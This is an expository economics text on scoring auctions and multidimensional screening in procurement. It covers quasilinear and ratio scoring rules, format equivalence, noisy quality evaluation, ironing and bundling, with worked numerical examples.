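Economists often try to infer firms' costs from their bids, for example to estimate what a different auction would have achieved. Asker and Cantillon note that their theorem limits what can be learned from scores. Because a score is one number and a type consists of several, very different populations of suppliers can generate the same data. This is true even if the analyst knows the form of the cost function. *Nonparametric identification and estimation of score auctions in multi-attribute procurement* (2021) shows that bids under a published quasilinear score reveal the pseudotypes, which are the most that scores can reveal.

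Full offers contain more information if they bind the supplier. When the factory offers quality 2.25 in a first-score auction, an analyst who knows that costs have the form *f* + *mq* can infer a marginal cost of 1, because a factory with that marginal cost would stop raising quality at 2.25. The analyst can then work out the fixed cost from the price and an estimate of the competition. This inference is less reliable in a second-score auction, where only the score binds, because the factory could offer a different mix of price and quality that also scores 1.125, then switch to quality 2.25 after winning. Changes in the scoring rule also provide information, because firms that tie under one rule can score differently under another, as the 2√*q* rule showed.

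### The same expected gain from different formats

Che showed that first-score and second-score auctions give the buyer the same expected gain when suppliers differ in one parameter and the points equal the buyer's value. Asker and Cantillon remove both restrictions. They show that two scoring auctions give the buyer the same expected gain if they use the same quasilinear scoring rule, if the same supplier wins for every combination of pseudotypes, and if a supplier with the lowest possible pseudotype expects the same profit in both.

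If a supplier's pseudotype rises by 0.01, its expected profit rises by 0.01 times its chance of winning, because it collects the extra margin only if it wins. Adding up these steps from the lowest pseudotype gives the supplier's expected profit, so that profit is the same in both auctions. The total gain is also the same, because the winner's quality depends on its type and the points schedule but not on the score it has to reach. The buyer gets the total gain minus the suppliers' profits, so its expected payoff is the same in both auctions.

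First-score and second-score auctions select the same winner if the suppliers' pseudotypes come from the same distribution, even if their costs do not. Suppose one firm always has a marginal cost of 1 and a fixed cost between 1.125 and 2.25, while its rival always has a marginal cost of 2 and a fixed cost between 0 and 1.125, with all values equally likely. Under the 3√*q* rule, each firm's pseudotype is spread evenly between 0 and 1.125. In a second-score auction, the buyer gets the lower of the two pseudotypes, which is 0.375 on average. In a first-score auction, each firm offers half its pseudotype, and the better offer also averages 0.375.

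The symmetry depends on the scoring rule. With 2√*q* points, the first firm's pseudotype would always be negative, and its rival would face no competition. A buyer that adjusts its points schedule can therefore change how evenly matched the bidders are, which affects whether the choice of auction format matters.

### Scoring against simpler procedures

Many buyers don't use a scoring rule. They may set a minimum standard and take the lowest price, or describe what they want in general terms and pick the offer they like best. Asker and Cantillon compare these procedures with a scoring auction in which points equal the buyer's value, assuming that the suppliers' types come from the same distribution. A buyer that chose its points more cleverly would do at least as well as in that auction.

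In the proof for minimum standards, suppliers have no reason to exceed the standard the buyer fixes, so the contest is an ordinary price auction. In its second-price version, the buyer gains what the runner-up could have offered at cost with that quality, while in a second-score auction the buyer gains what the runner-up could have offered at cost with the runner-up's own best quality. Every supplier's best offer is at least as good as its offer at the fixed standard, so the second-best offer is also at least as good when suppliers choose their own quality. The buyer therefore gains at least as much from the second-score auction, and the equivalence of formats extends this result to the other standard auctions.

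The example of the factory and the workshop shows how large the loss can be. A scoring auction between them gives the buyer 1.125. The figures below are for a second-price auction with a fixed standard.

| Required quality | Factory's cost | Workshop's cost | Price paid | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5625 | 1.6875 | 1.125 | 1.6875 | 0.5625 |
| 1.125 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.932 |
| 2.25 | 3.375 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

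A standard that suits one firm handicaps the other and weakens competition. The middle row shows the best result any standard could achieve here, but the buyer would have to know both firms' costs to choose that standard.

Suppliers may prefer a standard to scoring. With a standard of 2.25, the factory earns 1.125, whereas in the scoring auction the two firms compete away all profit. In a model with one private parameter, Christensen finds that the buyer always prefers scoring to price-only bidding, but bidders can prefer either. The paper quotes the auction theorist Paul Milgrom, who warned in 2004 that theory did not fully support the popular argument that scoring raises bidders' profits at no cost to the buyer.

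In a beauty contest, suppliers each submit one offer without knowing exactly how the buyer values quality. In a second-price format, they still offer to sell at cost but must guess which quality to offer. If the factory believes that the buyer values quality at 4√*q*, it will offer quality 4 at its cost of 5.125. This offer is worth 0.875 to a buyer whose true value is 3√*q*, while the factory's best offer would be worth 1.125. Publishing the scoring rule prevents such mistakes. In an open contest with many rounds, suppliers can try different combinations of price and quality until they find what the buyer likes. The disadvantage of not knowing the rule disappears as the bidding steps get smaller, but this requires a very large number of bids.

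A menu auction also avoids the guessing. Each supplier submits a schedule of prices for different qualities, and the buyer picks from it. In the second-price version, a supplier's dominant strategy is to list every quality at cost. The buyer then finds the item it prefers on each schedule, and the result is the same as in a scoring auction that uses the buyer's true values. The main drawback is that suppliers must prepare so many offers. The buyer must also convince them that it won't misstate its preferences afterwards to make the runner-up look better than it was.

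If the winner receives the price it asked, there is no general ranking of menus and scoring. With menus, the buyer has private information about its taste for quality. Suppliers would like to earn a larger margin from some buyers than from others, but any buyer can choose an item meant for someone else, so suppliers distort their menus. Asker and Cantillon prove that every equilibrium is inefficient when the buyer's taste for quality can take any value in a range.

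An inefficient auction can still be good for the buyer, and a model adapted from *Incentive Auctions and Information Revelation* (Biglaiser and Mezzetti, 2000) shows when. In the original model, several employers compete for the services of one worker. In the adapted version, each supplier has one private cost parameter, and the buyer's taste for quality is either weak or strong. A supplier fears that a buyer with a strong taste will settle for the cheap item, so it lowers that item's quality to make it less attractive. It can't lower the quality far, because a rival would then win the buyers with a weak taste, so it also cuts the price of the high-quality item. Buyers who care a lot about quality end up better off than in a scoring auction, and those who care less end up worse off. If the two tastes are far enough apart, neither type of buyer is tempted by the other's item, and the two procedures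 give the same result.

Buyers with a strong taste may lose this advantage if buyers choose the procedure after learning their own taste. Those who care less will choose scoring, so suppliers will infer from a menu auction that the buyer cares a lot. Once suppliers know the buyer's taste, the menu auction again yields what scoring would. Martimort and Stole (2025), in *Menu Auctions under Asymmetric Information*, study a related game in which the party choosing may accept several offers at once, and find the same kind of distortion in every equilibrium.

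Scoring has a further advantage when suppliers are unsure of their costs. Suppose a firm with no fixed cost will learn only after the award whether its marginal cost is 1 or 2, with equal chances. If it must commit to a quality beforehand, its best choice is quality 1, which gives an expected margin of 1.5. If it commits only to a score, it can deliver quality 2.25 when its marginal cost is 1 and quality 0.5625 when it is 2, for an average margin of 1.6875. This average replaces the pseudotype, and the rest of the theory still applies. American highway authorities use a reward and penalty scheme of this kind, so a contractor that runs into difficulties can finish later and accept a lower payment.

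### How people bid in practice

These rankings assume that suppliers find their best bids. Camboni, Corazzini and colleagues (2019) tested that assumption in *Bidding on price and quality*, using laboratory first-score auctions between two sellers. An offer with quality *q* and price *p* scored 50 + 2*q* − *p*, and producing quality *q* cost the seller *q*²/(4*θ*). The only private parameter was each seller's own *θ*, a whole number from 1 to 10. A seller's best quality was 4*θ*, whatever it believed about its rival.

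Price-only bidding with a fixed quality gave the worst results, as predicted. But the advantage of scoring was much smaller than in theory, and an auction with a fixed price, where sellers competed on quality alone, did just as well. In the scoring auctions, sellers offered more quality than they should have and raised their prices by even more. A significant number of contracts also went to the seller with higher costs. Camboni and colleagues attribute these problems to the difficulty of choosing price and quality at once. Using a statistical model of bidding errors, they found larger errors when sellers had to choose both.

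In an experiment by Martin Bichler, which Camboni and colleagues review, buyers did better with first-score than with second-score auctions, although the equivalence theorem predicts no difference. Second-score auctions should also be easier for suppliers, because they don't have to choose a profit margin.

Field evidence is more favorable to scoring, though it comes from first-score auctions. Gregory Lewis and Patrick Bajari compared A+B bidding with price-only bidding in more than 1,300 California highway contracts awarded between 2003 and 2008. According to the same review, A+B contracts cost slightly more, but contractors finished much sooner, and the benefit to commuters far outweighed the extra cost.

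## Scoring rules that are not linear in price, and scores measured with error

A score that divides quality by price is not quasilinear, and relabeling the scores doesn't make it so. Taking logarithms turns *q*/*p* into log *q* − log *p*, which ranks offers in the same order, but an extra dollar still lowers the score of a low-priced offer more than that of a high-priced one. *Procurement Auctions with General Price-Quality Evaluation* (Hanazono, Nakabayashi and Tsuruoka, 2013) reports that Australia's health department has used a ratio, as have the Japanese and American agencies already mentioned. *Theory, Identification, and Estimation for Scoring Auctions* (Hanazono, Hirose and colleagues, 2016) also describes a hybrid from American highway contracting, which divides a contractor's A+B bid by a mark for past performance.

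### The winner's quality now depends on its rival

Suppose an offer scores *q*/*p* and a supplier's cost is *F* + *mq*². A supplier that must reach a score of *s* can charge *q*/*s* for quality *q*, so the required score sets a price per unit of quality, 1/*s*. The supplier's profit is

*q*/*s* − *F* − *mq*².

The best quality is 1/(2*ms*), which gives a profit of 1/(4*ms*²) − *F*. The profit falls as *s* rises and reaches zero at *s* = 1/(2√(*Fm*)).

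A small supplier with *F* = 1 and *m* = 1 breaks even at a score of 0.5, with quality 1 at a price of 2. A large supplier with *F* = 4 and *m* = 0.25 breaks even at the same score, with quality 4 at a price of 8. Each supplier's profit falls as the required score rises, so Vickrey's argument still applies and offering the break-even score is a dominant strategy. In 2013 Hanazono and colleagues proved this for any rule under which more quality improves the score and a higher price worsens it. Their result allows suppliers to have any number of private cost parameters and correlated costs.

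What changes is everything that happens after the award.

| Required score | Price per unit of quality | Small supplier: quality, profit | Large supplier: quality, profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1, 0 | 4, 0 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.25, 0.5625 | 5, 2.25 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2, 3 | 8, 12 |

Unlike under a quasilinear rule, a weaker rival raises the price of every unit, so the winner supplies more. Like a firm in an ordinary market when the price is above its break-even level, the winner expands beyond the scale at which its average cost is lowest.

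The buyer therefore gets the most quality when competition is weakest, whether or not it wants that much. A buyer that values quality at 3√*q*, as in the earlier examples, gains 1 when the small supplier delivers quality 1 at a price of 2. It gains only 0.23 from quality 1.25 at a price of 3.125, and it loses 3.76 on quality 2 at a price of 8. A ratio also ignores the size of the purchase. The large supplier's offer of quality 4 at a price of 8 ties with the small supplier's offer of quality 1 at a price of 2, but this buyer would lose 2 on the larger purchase.

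The table also shows that two suppliers with the same break-even score can earn very different profits at 0.4, so a single number no longer fully describes a supplier.

### When suppliers that tie bid differently

The large supplier offers the same score as the small one in a first-score auction. Its profit is four times the small supplier's at every score, but multiplying a profit by four doesn't change which score best balances the chance of winning against the profit from winning. The large supplier is a scaled-up copy of the small one, since 4 + 0.25*q*² equals 4 × (1 + (*q*/4)²). The 2013 paper by Hanazono and colleagues shows that under a ratio rule such copies always bid the same score while offering different prices and qualities.

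Bids do diverge when profits grow at different rates. Suppose a third supplier can provide any quality up to 1 at a cost of 2. It too breaks even at a score of 0.5. If it must reach a score of only 0.4, it earns 0.5 instead of the small supplier's 0.5625, because it can't provide more quality when the price per unit goes up.

Suppose each of these two suppliers faces a rival whose price per unit of quality is equally likely to be anything from 2 to 4. If the capped supplier asks *r* per unit, its expected profit is proportional to (*r* − 2)(4 − *r*), and its best choice is 3. The small supplier's expected profit is proportional to (*r*²/4 − 1)(4 − *r*), and its best choice is about 3.10. The small supplier asks for more because a firm that can expand gains more from a high price.

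This can put the wrong supplier in front, depending on who else might have been bidding. If the capped supplier's cost is raised to 2.1, its break-even score is worse than the small supplier's, so it always ranks behind the small supplier in a second-score auction. In a first-score auction against the rivals just described, the capped supplier asks 3.05 and ranks ahead of the small one. If the rivals are tougher and ask between 2 and 2.4, the capped supplier asks 2.25, the small one asks 2.20, and the small one ranks ahead again.

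In their 2016 paper, Hanazono and colleagues replace the pseudotype with a number that varies with the score. Under a ratio rule, this number is the supplier's average cost per unit at the quality it would choose for that score. At a score of 0.4, it is 2.05 for both the small and the large supplier and 2 for the original capped one. The analyst needs the equilibrium scores to calculate these numbers, but those scores depend on the numbers, so the two-step method for quasilinear rules doesn't work. Hanazono and colleagues still prove that a first-score auction has exactly one symmetric equilibrium in which higher costs lead to worse scores, provided one of the private parameters is a fixed cost.

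Feffer asks when the ranking of suppliers stays the same for every distribution of types. Quality *q* costs each of the two suppliers *f* + *mq*<sup>η</sup>, where *f* and *m* are private and the exponent *η* is the same for both. The ranking stays the same exactly when first-score and second-score auctions give each type the same chance of winning, the same expected payment and the same expected *q*<sup>η</sup>. This is because every supplier cuts its margin as rivals get tougher, so its bid approaches its break-even offer. A ranking that stays the same for every distribution must therefore match the break-even ranking, which second-score auctions use.

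A scoring rule passes Feffer's test if the value of *q*<sup>η</sup> in a supplier's break-even offer is a linear function of the supplier's fixed cost. Quasilinear rules pass because fixed cost does not affect quality under them. The ratio rule also passes when *η* is above 1, because the value is then *f*/((*η* − 1)*m*). For *η* = 2, this gives 1 for the small supplier and 16 for the large one. A rule that multiplies the price by a discount that grows with quality, such as *p* × (*Q* − *q*) for a fixed number *Q*, fails. A first-score bidder then needs to know the whole distribution of rival types, because no finite list of averages is enough. The capped supplier's costs do not have Feffer's form, which is why that supplier could upset the ranking under a ratio rule.

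### Which format gives the better average

Even when both formats choose the same winner, their average scores can differ. Dastidar's *On some aspects of Scoring Auctions* solves the case in which suppliers differ only in fixed cost. In one example, the score is *q*/*p*, the cost is ½*q*² + *θ*, and each of two suppliers has a *θ* drawn uniformly between 1 and 2. A supplier offers quality √(2 + *θ*) at a price of 2 + *θ* in a first-score auction, and quality √(2*θ*) at a price of 2*θ* in a second-score auction. The average score the winner has to deliver is 0.5487 in the first-score auction and 0.5523 in the second-score auction.

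The gap can be explained by the margin a supplier has left after paying its variable cost. At a price of *r* per unit, the supplier chooses quality *r* and has a margin of ½*r*² to cover its fixed cost *θ*. Both formats are then ordinary auctions in which suppliers bid for this margin. The winner's margin equals the runner-up's fixed cost in the second-score auction, and the average fixed cost of the rivals the winner would beat in the first-score auction. The margin averages 1.67 in both formats, so the average payment, which is twice the margin, is 3.33 in both.

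But the margin varies more in the second-score auction, and the score is 1 divided by the square root of twice the margin. A low margin raises this score by more than an equally unusual high margin lowers it, so variation increases the average score. Variation has the opposite effect on quality, which is the square root of twice the margin. Quality averages 1.825 in the first-score auction and 1.821 in the second-score auction. A buyer that values each unit of quality at a fixed sum would slightly prefer the first-score auction, which gives it more quality for the same average payment.

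Dastidar concludes that in many cases an auctioneer would do better with second scores, and a general theorem by Hanazono and colleagues supports the same conclusion for ratio rules. If a supplier's profit grows at an increasing rate as the price per unit rises, suppliers bid less aggressively in a first-score auction, and the buyer pays more per unit on average. Both conclusions assume that the buyer measures success by the score. In their 2016 paper, Hanazono and colleagues warn that a score only ranks offers, so stretching the scale can change a comparison of average scores without changing any bids. They also find that when the score is linear in price, the averages are equal only if the rule is quasilinear.

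Other rules can give the same average score in both formats by coincidence. For instance, in another of Dastidar's examples the score is 10*q* − *p*² and the cost is *q* + *θ*, so suppliers always ask a price of 5 and compete only on quality.

Under a ratio scoring rule, more competition can lower the quality offered in a first-score auction. In Dastidar's first example, the supplier with the lowest possible cost offers quality 1.73 against one rival but only 1.48 against nine, because more competition lowers the price per unit. In a second-score auction, it offers 1.41 whatever the number of rivals, although it may deliver more.

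Explicit solutions like Dastidar's are rare. *Equilibrium bids in practical multi-attribute auctions* (Wang and Liu, 2014) studies bids in first-score auctions under another specific rule that is not quasilinear. *Beyond Quasilinearity* (Hanazono and colleagues) returns to the ratio rule, with one private parameter and one dimension of quality.

The choice of auction format or scoring rule may matter little in practice. Hanazono and colleagues (2016) studied Japanese construction auctions that used a ratio scoring rule. In their preliminary estimates, changing the auction format would improve the buyer's utility by about 0.7%, and changing the scoring rule would improve it by about as much. Scoring improved the buyer's utility by 1.0% to 8.7% over price-only auctions, depending on the quality standard those auctions set, and a price-only auction with a well-chosen standard did almost as well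 as scoring.

### When reviewers misjudge quality

So far, we have assumed that everyone agrees on how many points an offer deserves, but many tenders ask for ideas, which reviewers have to judge. If a city wants night-time street works to be safe for pedestrians, one firm may propose steel plates over the holes and another lighting, and reviewers have to decide which is better. Sano and Tsuruoka (2026), in *Uncertain Quality Evaluation in Procurement Auctions*, cite Hidenori Takahashi's study of Florida transport contracts, where disagreement among reviewers about the same proposal accounted for about half of all variation in quality scores.

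Their model returns to a quasilinear rule and one private cost parameter. The buyer gains *q* − *p* from a contract, but an offer's score is *q* − *p* plus a random error that does not depend on the offers. The winner delivers the quality it offered and adjusts only its price, until its evaluated score equals the loser's. This problem therefore differs from that of quality that nobody can verify after delivery.

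Suppose a supplier offers quality worth 1 that costs it 0.4, so its break-even score is 0.6. Its rival's offer deserves a score of 0.5, but the reviewers overrate it by 0.2. To match the resulting 0.7, the supplier would have to charge 0.3, which is less than its cost, so it prefers to lose, and a truthful bid does lose. If the reviewers instead underrate the rival by 0.2, the supplier wins with a truthful bid and charges 0.7. The error shifts the score the supplier has to beat and the price it receives by the same amount, and the supplier's bid can't affect the error. Truthful bidding is therefore a dominant strategy for any distribution of errors and any number of bidders. An earlier version of the paper, Sano and Tsuruoka (2025), has the same result under the same assumptions.

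The quasilinear rule matters here because quality stays fixed after the bid. A winner under a ratio rule would want to change its quality at that point, while a quasilinear winner would not. Suppose the small supplier from earlier, with costs of 1 + *q*², has to commit to a quality when it bids. If it offers quality 1 at cost, it earns 0.5 against a rival asking 2.5 per unit and 0.04 against one asking 2.04. If it offers quality 1.25 at cost, it earns 0.5625 against the first rival but loses to the second. Neither offer is best against both rivals, so the supplier has no dominant strategy even when scores are measured without error. Sano and Tsuruoka leave ratio rules with noisy evaluation to future work.

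In a first-score auction, errors weaken the reason to bid aggressively, because a better offer may still lose and a worse one may still win. Sano and Tsuruoka find an explicit solution for two bidders when the difference between the two errors is spread evenly over a range of width *w*, centered on zero. This range must be at least as wide as the range of break-even scores. A supplier with a break-even score of *v* then offers a score of

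½(*v* + *μ* − *w*),

where *μ* is the average break-even score.

If break-even scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and *w* is 1, the best possible supplier offers a score of 0.25, whereas without errors it would offer 0.5. The worst possible supplier still has a one-in-four chance of winning, so it offers −0.25, which means it charges 0.25 more than its quality is worth. The formulas give the following averages for this case.

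| | Buyer's gain | Suppliers' profit | Total | Better supplier wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors, either format | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 100% |
| Errors, second-score | 0.229 | 0.406 | 0.635 | 79% |
| Errors, first-score | 0.042 | 0.542 | 0.583 | 67% |

Bids in a first-score auction are only half as far apart as break-even scores, so errors more often change who wins. But most of the buyer's extra loss comes from higher margins.

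The gap is this large partly because the example is extreme. The errors can shift the comparison between two offers by up to half the range of break-even scores in either direction. The model also sets no effective price limit, and half of all suppliers offer negative scores in the first-score auction. A buyer that could reject offers with negative scores would avoid part of the loss. The theorem that the buyer gains more from second scores requires further conditions, such as a symmetric distribution of break-even scores or an even wider range of errors. For other kinds of error, the first-score auction has no explicit solution, but the second-score auction still picks the better supplier more often as long as first-score bids are closer together than break-even scores.

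Under the quasilinear rule, errors lower average quality because weaker suppliers win more often. But in Takahashi's simulations of the Florida auctions, which used a ratio rule, more uncertainty raised both price and quality. Sano and Tsuruoka suggest that the scoring rule explains the difference, because errors weaken competition and, under a ratio rule, a supplier facing less competition offers more quality at a higher price.

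## Why screening on several private parameters is hard

Under a quasilinear rule, a supplier with ten private cost parameters can bid as simply as a supplier with one, because only its pseudotype matters. The buyer's task does not simplify in the same way. The buyer has to decide how much quality to order from each type and how often each type should win, and can influence both only through terms that suppliers choose for themselves. Economists call this screening. Che's formula solves the problem for one private parameter if virtual cost rises with actual cost, and there is a well-understood repair for cases where virtual cost falls over some range. With several parameters, there is usually no such formula.

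### Ironing with one private parameter

Suppose two suppliers compete for a fixed job. A quarter of all possible suppliers have costs spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the other three-quarters have costs spread evenly between 2 and 3. Virtual cost, *θ* + *F*(*θ*)/*f*(*θ*), is 2*θ* − 1 for costs below 2 and 2*θ* − 1.67 for costs above 2. It rises to 3 as costs approach 2, drops to 2.33, and then rises again.

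The drop occurs because three times as many suppliers have costs just above 2 as just below it. Above 2, the buyer therefore gets three times as many purchases for the same increase in the rents of lower-cost suppliers.

A supplier with a cost of 2.05 has a virtual cost of 2.43, while one with a cost of 1.9 has a virtual cost of 2.8, so the buyer would rather hire the higher-cost supplier. No auction can make that supplier more likely to win. If its bid won more often, any payment that made the extra work worthwhile at a cost of 2.05 would make it even more worthwhile at a cost of 1.9, so the lower-cost supplier would submit the same bid.

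The best the buyer can do is to treat the two alike, and ironing determines which other types belong in the same bunch. Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen invented the procedure in 1978 for a monopolist's product line, and Roger Myerson adapted it to auctions in 1981. Let *h* be the virtual cost that the buyer assigns to the whole bunch. The bunch starts where 2*θ* − 1 equals *h* and ends where 2*θ* − 1.67 equals *h*. Its members below 2 have virtual costs above *h*, and its members above 2 have virtual costs below *h*. Weighted by the number of suppliers, the two discrepancies must cancel:

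¼ · (3 − *h*)²/4 = ¾ · (*h* − 2.33)²/4.

The solution is *h* = 2.577. The bunch runs from a cost of 1.789 to 2.122 and contains about 14% of suppliers.

*Optimal Hotelling Auctions* (Loertscher and Muir, 2024) gives an equivalent method based on total spending, which shows why bunching saves money. To buy from a quarter of suppliers at a single price, the buyer must offer 2, which costs 0.5 per supplier approached. It could instead choose at random between 1.789, which 19.7% accept, and 2.122, which 34.2% accept. If it offers the higher price 36.6% of the time, it still buys from a quarter of suppliers on average but spends only 0.489 per supplier approached.

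In the auction, the lottery is a coin toss. When both suppliers belong to the bunch, each wins with probability one-half, and the winner receives 2.122. A supplier with a cost below 1.789 beats any bunched rival and receives 1.955, which it accepts because its alternative is the coin toss. Truthful bidding is still a dominant strategy. For example, a supplier with a cost of 1.9 that faces a bunched rival expects to earn 0.111 from the coin toss, but would earn only 0.055 by posing as a cheaper type to win for certain.

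A strict ranking of bids rules out the coin toss, since it always puts the supplier with a cost of 1.9 ahead of the one with a cost of 2.05. Scoring auctions have the same problem when quality varies. Suppose the buyer values quality at 3√*q*, as before, and quality *q* costs *θq*. Ironing then assigns every supplier in the bunch a quality of 0.339. The buyer can get this with a kink in the points schedule, where the points per unit of quality drop from 2.122 to 1.789. But suppliers with costs of 1.8 and 2.1 per unit still pay different amounts to provide that quality, so their break-even scores differ by 0.1 and the cheaper one always beats the other. In this example, the strict ranking reduces the buyer's expected gain by less than 0.05%, so the failure matters more in theory than in practice.

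*Optimal Auction in a Multidimensional World* (Zheng, 2000) combines scoring with ironing, and its formula for the best mechanism splits the win equally among tied bidders. It also states that a second-score auction produces the same outcome, even when ironing is necessary. The proof assumes that a bidder's ironed value strictly rises with its type, but one of the paper's lemmas shows that this value is constant across a bunch. The statement holds when virtual values rise throughout, but otherwise the auction needs an extra rule that creates ties.

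### Two goods and one bundle

Much of the theory of screening on several private parameters concerns a monopolist selling to customers with private tastes. A buyer facing one supplier with private costs has the same kind of problem with the signs reversed. The buyer leaves rents to a low-cost supplier for the same reason that the monopolist leaves them to customers who value the good highly.

Suppose a seller has two goods that cost nothing to produce. Each customer values each good at either 1 or 2, with equal chances, and the two values are independent. If the seller prices the goods separately, it can charge 1 for a good and always sell it, or charge 2 and sell it half the time. Either way, it earns an average of 2 per customer from the two goods. If it instead sells them only as a bundle for 3, the three-quarters of customers who value at least one good at 2 will buy, and the seller earns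 an average of 2.25 per customer.

A seller earns more by bundling the two goods than by selling them separately, even though the goods are unrelated in production and use and customers' tastes for them are independent. Bundling helps because the amount customers would pay for both goods varies proportionally less than the amount they would pay for either one.

Rochet (2024), in *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years*, surveys cases in which the best menu includes lotteries, such as one good for certain and a chance of getting the other. For some distributions of tastes, the best menu needs infinitely many such offers. Sergiu Hart and Philip Reny found cases in which the seller's highest possible revenue falls when customers come to value the goods more. But theorists have proved that when values are spread evenly, ordinary bundles without lotteries are best for up to six goods, and numerical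 work with neural networks supports this for up to ten.

The two-good example also shows why the usual method fails. With one good, a customer who values it at 2 can only pose as one who values it at 1, so the seller knows which temptation determines the rent. With two goods, a customer who values both at 2 can pose as any of three other types. Suppose the seller considers only the temptation to pose as the lowest type. It plans to sell nothing to that type, and to charge 3 to customers with one high value and 4 to customers with two. This would earn 2.5 if customers took the offers meant for them. But customers with two high values would take the offer at 3, and revenue would fall to 2.25.

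### Utility as a convex surface

Rochet and Choné (1998), in *Ironing, Sweeping, and Multidimensional Screening*, set out the general problem for a product with several qualities. With two qualities, a customer's type is a pair of tastes (*t*₁, *t*₂), and a product with qualities *q*₁ and *q*₂ at price *p* gives the customer a utility of

*t*₁*q*₁ + *t*₂*q*₂ − *p*.

Every customer picks the best offer on the seller's menu or buys nothing. Let *U*(*t*) be the utility that type *t* gets. The utility from each offer changes along a straight line as tastes change, and *U* is the highest of these lines at every point. It is therefore convex, which means its graph can bend upward but never downward. The slopes of *U* are the qualities the customer chooses, because if *t*₁ rises by 0.01 and the customer keeps the same product, utility rises by 0.01 times *q*₁.

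Jean-Charles Rochet had shown in 1987 that the reverse holds too. Any convex *U* can come from some price list, which offers type *t* the qualities given by the slopes of *U* at a price of *t*₁*q*₁ + *t*₂*q*₂ − *U*(*t*). Instead of choosing prices, the seller can therefore choose a convex function *U* that never falls below zero, and maximize the average of

*t*₁*q*₁ + *t*₂*q*₂ − *C*(*q*₁, *q*₂) − *U*(*t*),

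where *C* is the cost of the product. This is the total gain from trade minus the customer's rent.

With one quality, convexity means only that keener customers never get less quality. With two, the slopes of utility must also imply the same utility for each type, whichever parameter is raised first. Suppose a seller wanted to set *q*₁ equal to *t*₂ and *q*₂ equal to zero for everyone. If type (0, 0) has a utility of 0, raising *t*₁ to 1 and then *t*₂ to 1 leaves utility at 0, but raising *t*₂ first and then *t*₁ increases it to 1. Type (1, 1) can't have both utilities, so no menu can produce these qualities.

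When the qualities do fit together, all of the infinitely many paths give the same rent, so the two-step method behind Che's formula does not work. With one parameter, the seller or buyer can attribute each rent to the types that cause it, as virtual cost does, and then choose the best quality for each type separately. With two parameters, the rent of a customer at (1, 1) could be attributed to the types along the diagonal, along two sides of the square, or to some mixture of them. The right choice depends on which types would be tempted to pose as which others, which in turn depends on the menu the seller is trying to find.

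### Why the seller turns some customers away

Mark Armstrong showed in 1996 that when customers have several private tastes, a seller will usually exclude some customers altogether, even if all of them would pay far more than the product costs. Rochet's survey gives a short version of the argument, which compares the effects of a small price increase.

Suppose a seller's product has only one quality dimension. Customers' tastes *t* are spread evenly between 5 and 6, and quality *q* costs ½*q*². The seller's most profitable menu gives type *t* a quality of 2*t* − 6. The customer with a taste of 5 gets quality 4 for 20, which leaves the seller a profit of 12 and the customer no rent. If the seller raises all prices by 0.1, it loses about 2.5% of its customers and nearly 0.3 in profit, but gains less than 0.1 from the rest, so the increase lowers its total profit.

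Now suppose the seller offers two such qualities, and each customer's tastes for the two are independent. If the seller prices the qualities separately, a customer with tastes (5, 5) brings a profit of 24 and again has no rent. Raising the price of the whole product by 0.1 still earns almost 0.1 more per customer. But it drives away only customers whose tastes are both very close to 5, about three in 10,000, so the lost profit is less than 0.01 per customer.

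More generally, a price increase of *ε* brings in about *ε*, while the loss is proportional to *ε* with one taste, to *ε*² with two, and to higher powers with more. With two or more tastes, the gain therefore exceeds the loss when the increase is small enough, so the seller raises prices until it excludes a noticeable group. In this example, the best menu excludes about one customer in 200.

Zheng extended the result to auctions. If bidders' types fill a region in two or more dimensions whose boundary has no straight stretches, an auction that always sells the object, such as a second-price auction without a reserve price, is not the best for the seller. This is true even if the second characteristic doesn't affect what anyone would pay. Suppose types are spread evenly over a thin oval and only the horizontal coordinate, which runs from 10 to 11, affects a bidder's value. The oval narrows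 to a point at 10, so few bidders have values near 10 and the seller loses little by refusing to sell to them.

The narrowing causes this result, and a single private value with equally few bidders near the bottom would also lead to exclusion. The effect can be tiny, as in the oval example, where the best reserve price is about 10.0015 and excludes roughly one bidder in 10,000. *The monopolist's free boundary problem in the plane* (McCann, Rankin and Zhang, 2024) extends Armstrong's result to regions with straight edges, where the customers without rent either make up a positive share of the population or occupy part of the region's boundary.

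### Participation against convexity

Excluded customers all get the same treatment, so exclusion is a form of bunching. Rochet and Choné found that bunching also occurs among customers who buy. Several types with different tastes get the same product, even though the distribution of tastes has no irregularities. In their model, a seller that knew each customer's tastes would give every type a different product.

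The cause is a conflict between two constraints. In the earlier example, the seller offers two qualities and tastes are spread evenly over the square from 5 to 6. If the seller could ignore convexity, it would leave no rent to customers along the left and bottom edges of the square, including those at (5, 6) and (6, 5), but some rent to customers between those two points, such as the one at (5.5, 5.5). No menu can do this, because the tastes (5.5, 5.5) are the average of the other two pairs. An offer that gives the middle customer a utility of 0.1 therefore gives the other two an average utility of 0.1, so at least one of them could earn a rent by accepting it.

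The customers without rent must therefore form a convex group. If the group included all of both edges, it would also include everyone on or below the line from (5, 6) to (6, 5), who make up half of the market. The seller doesn't want to lose that many customers, so it compromises by leaving some rent to customers along the edges and selling the same product to customers with quite different tastes.

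Rochet and Choné derive a test that detects this conflict, and conclude that bunching is the normal case. Robert Wilson had earlier solved an example without bunching, in which tastes are spread evenly over a quarter disk with its corner at the origin. The best menu excludes a third of the customers and gives every other type its own product. But if the quarter disk moves up and to the right, however slightly, bunching appears.

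An economist can rule out bunching by assuming a well-behaved distribution of types when there is one private parameter, but not when there are several, because the conflict then comes from the shape and position of the set of types.

### Sweeping and the square

To find the best menu, Rochet and Choné ask how much profit the seller would lose by giving each type slightly more utility. Where every type gets its own product, this marginal loss must be zero, because otherwise the seller could improve the menu. For tastes spread evenly over a square and a cost of ½(*q*₁² + *q*₂²), this means that the rate at which *q*₁ rises with *t*₁ and the rate at which *q*₂ rises with *t*₂ must add up to 3. On the top edge of the square, where *t*₂ is highest, *q*₂ must also be efficient, much as Che's best supplier delivers the efficient quality.

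Within a bunch, marginal losses can differ from zero as long as they balance. Rochet and Choné call this balance condition sweeping, a term from potential theory. It requires that moving the negative losses outward, without changing their total or center of gravity, can produce the positive ones. With one parameter, the condition is the same as ironing.

In their solution for the square from 5 to 6, customers with the same total taste *τ* = *t*₁ + *t*₂ buy the same product if *τ* lies between about 10.10 and 10.82. Both of its qualities equal

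¾*τ* − 2.5 − 1/(2(*τ* − 10)).

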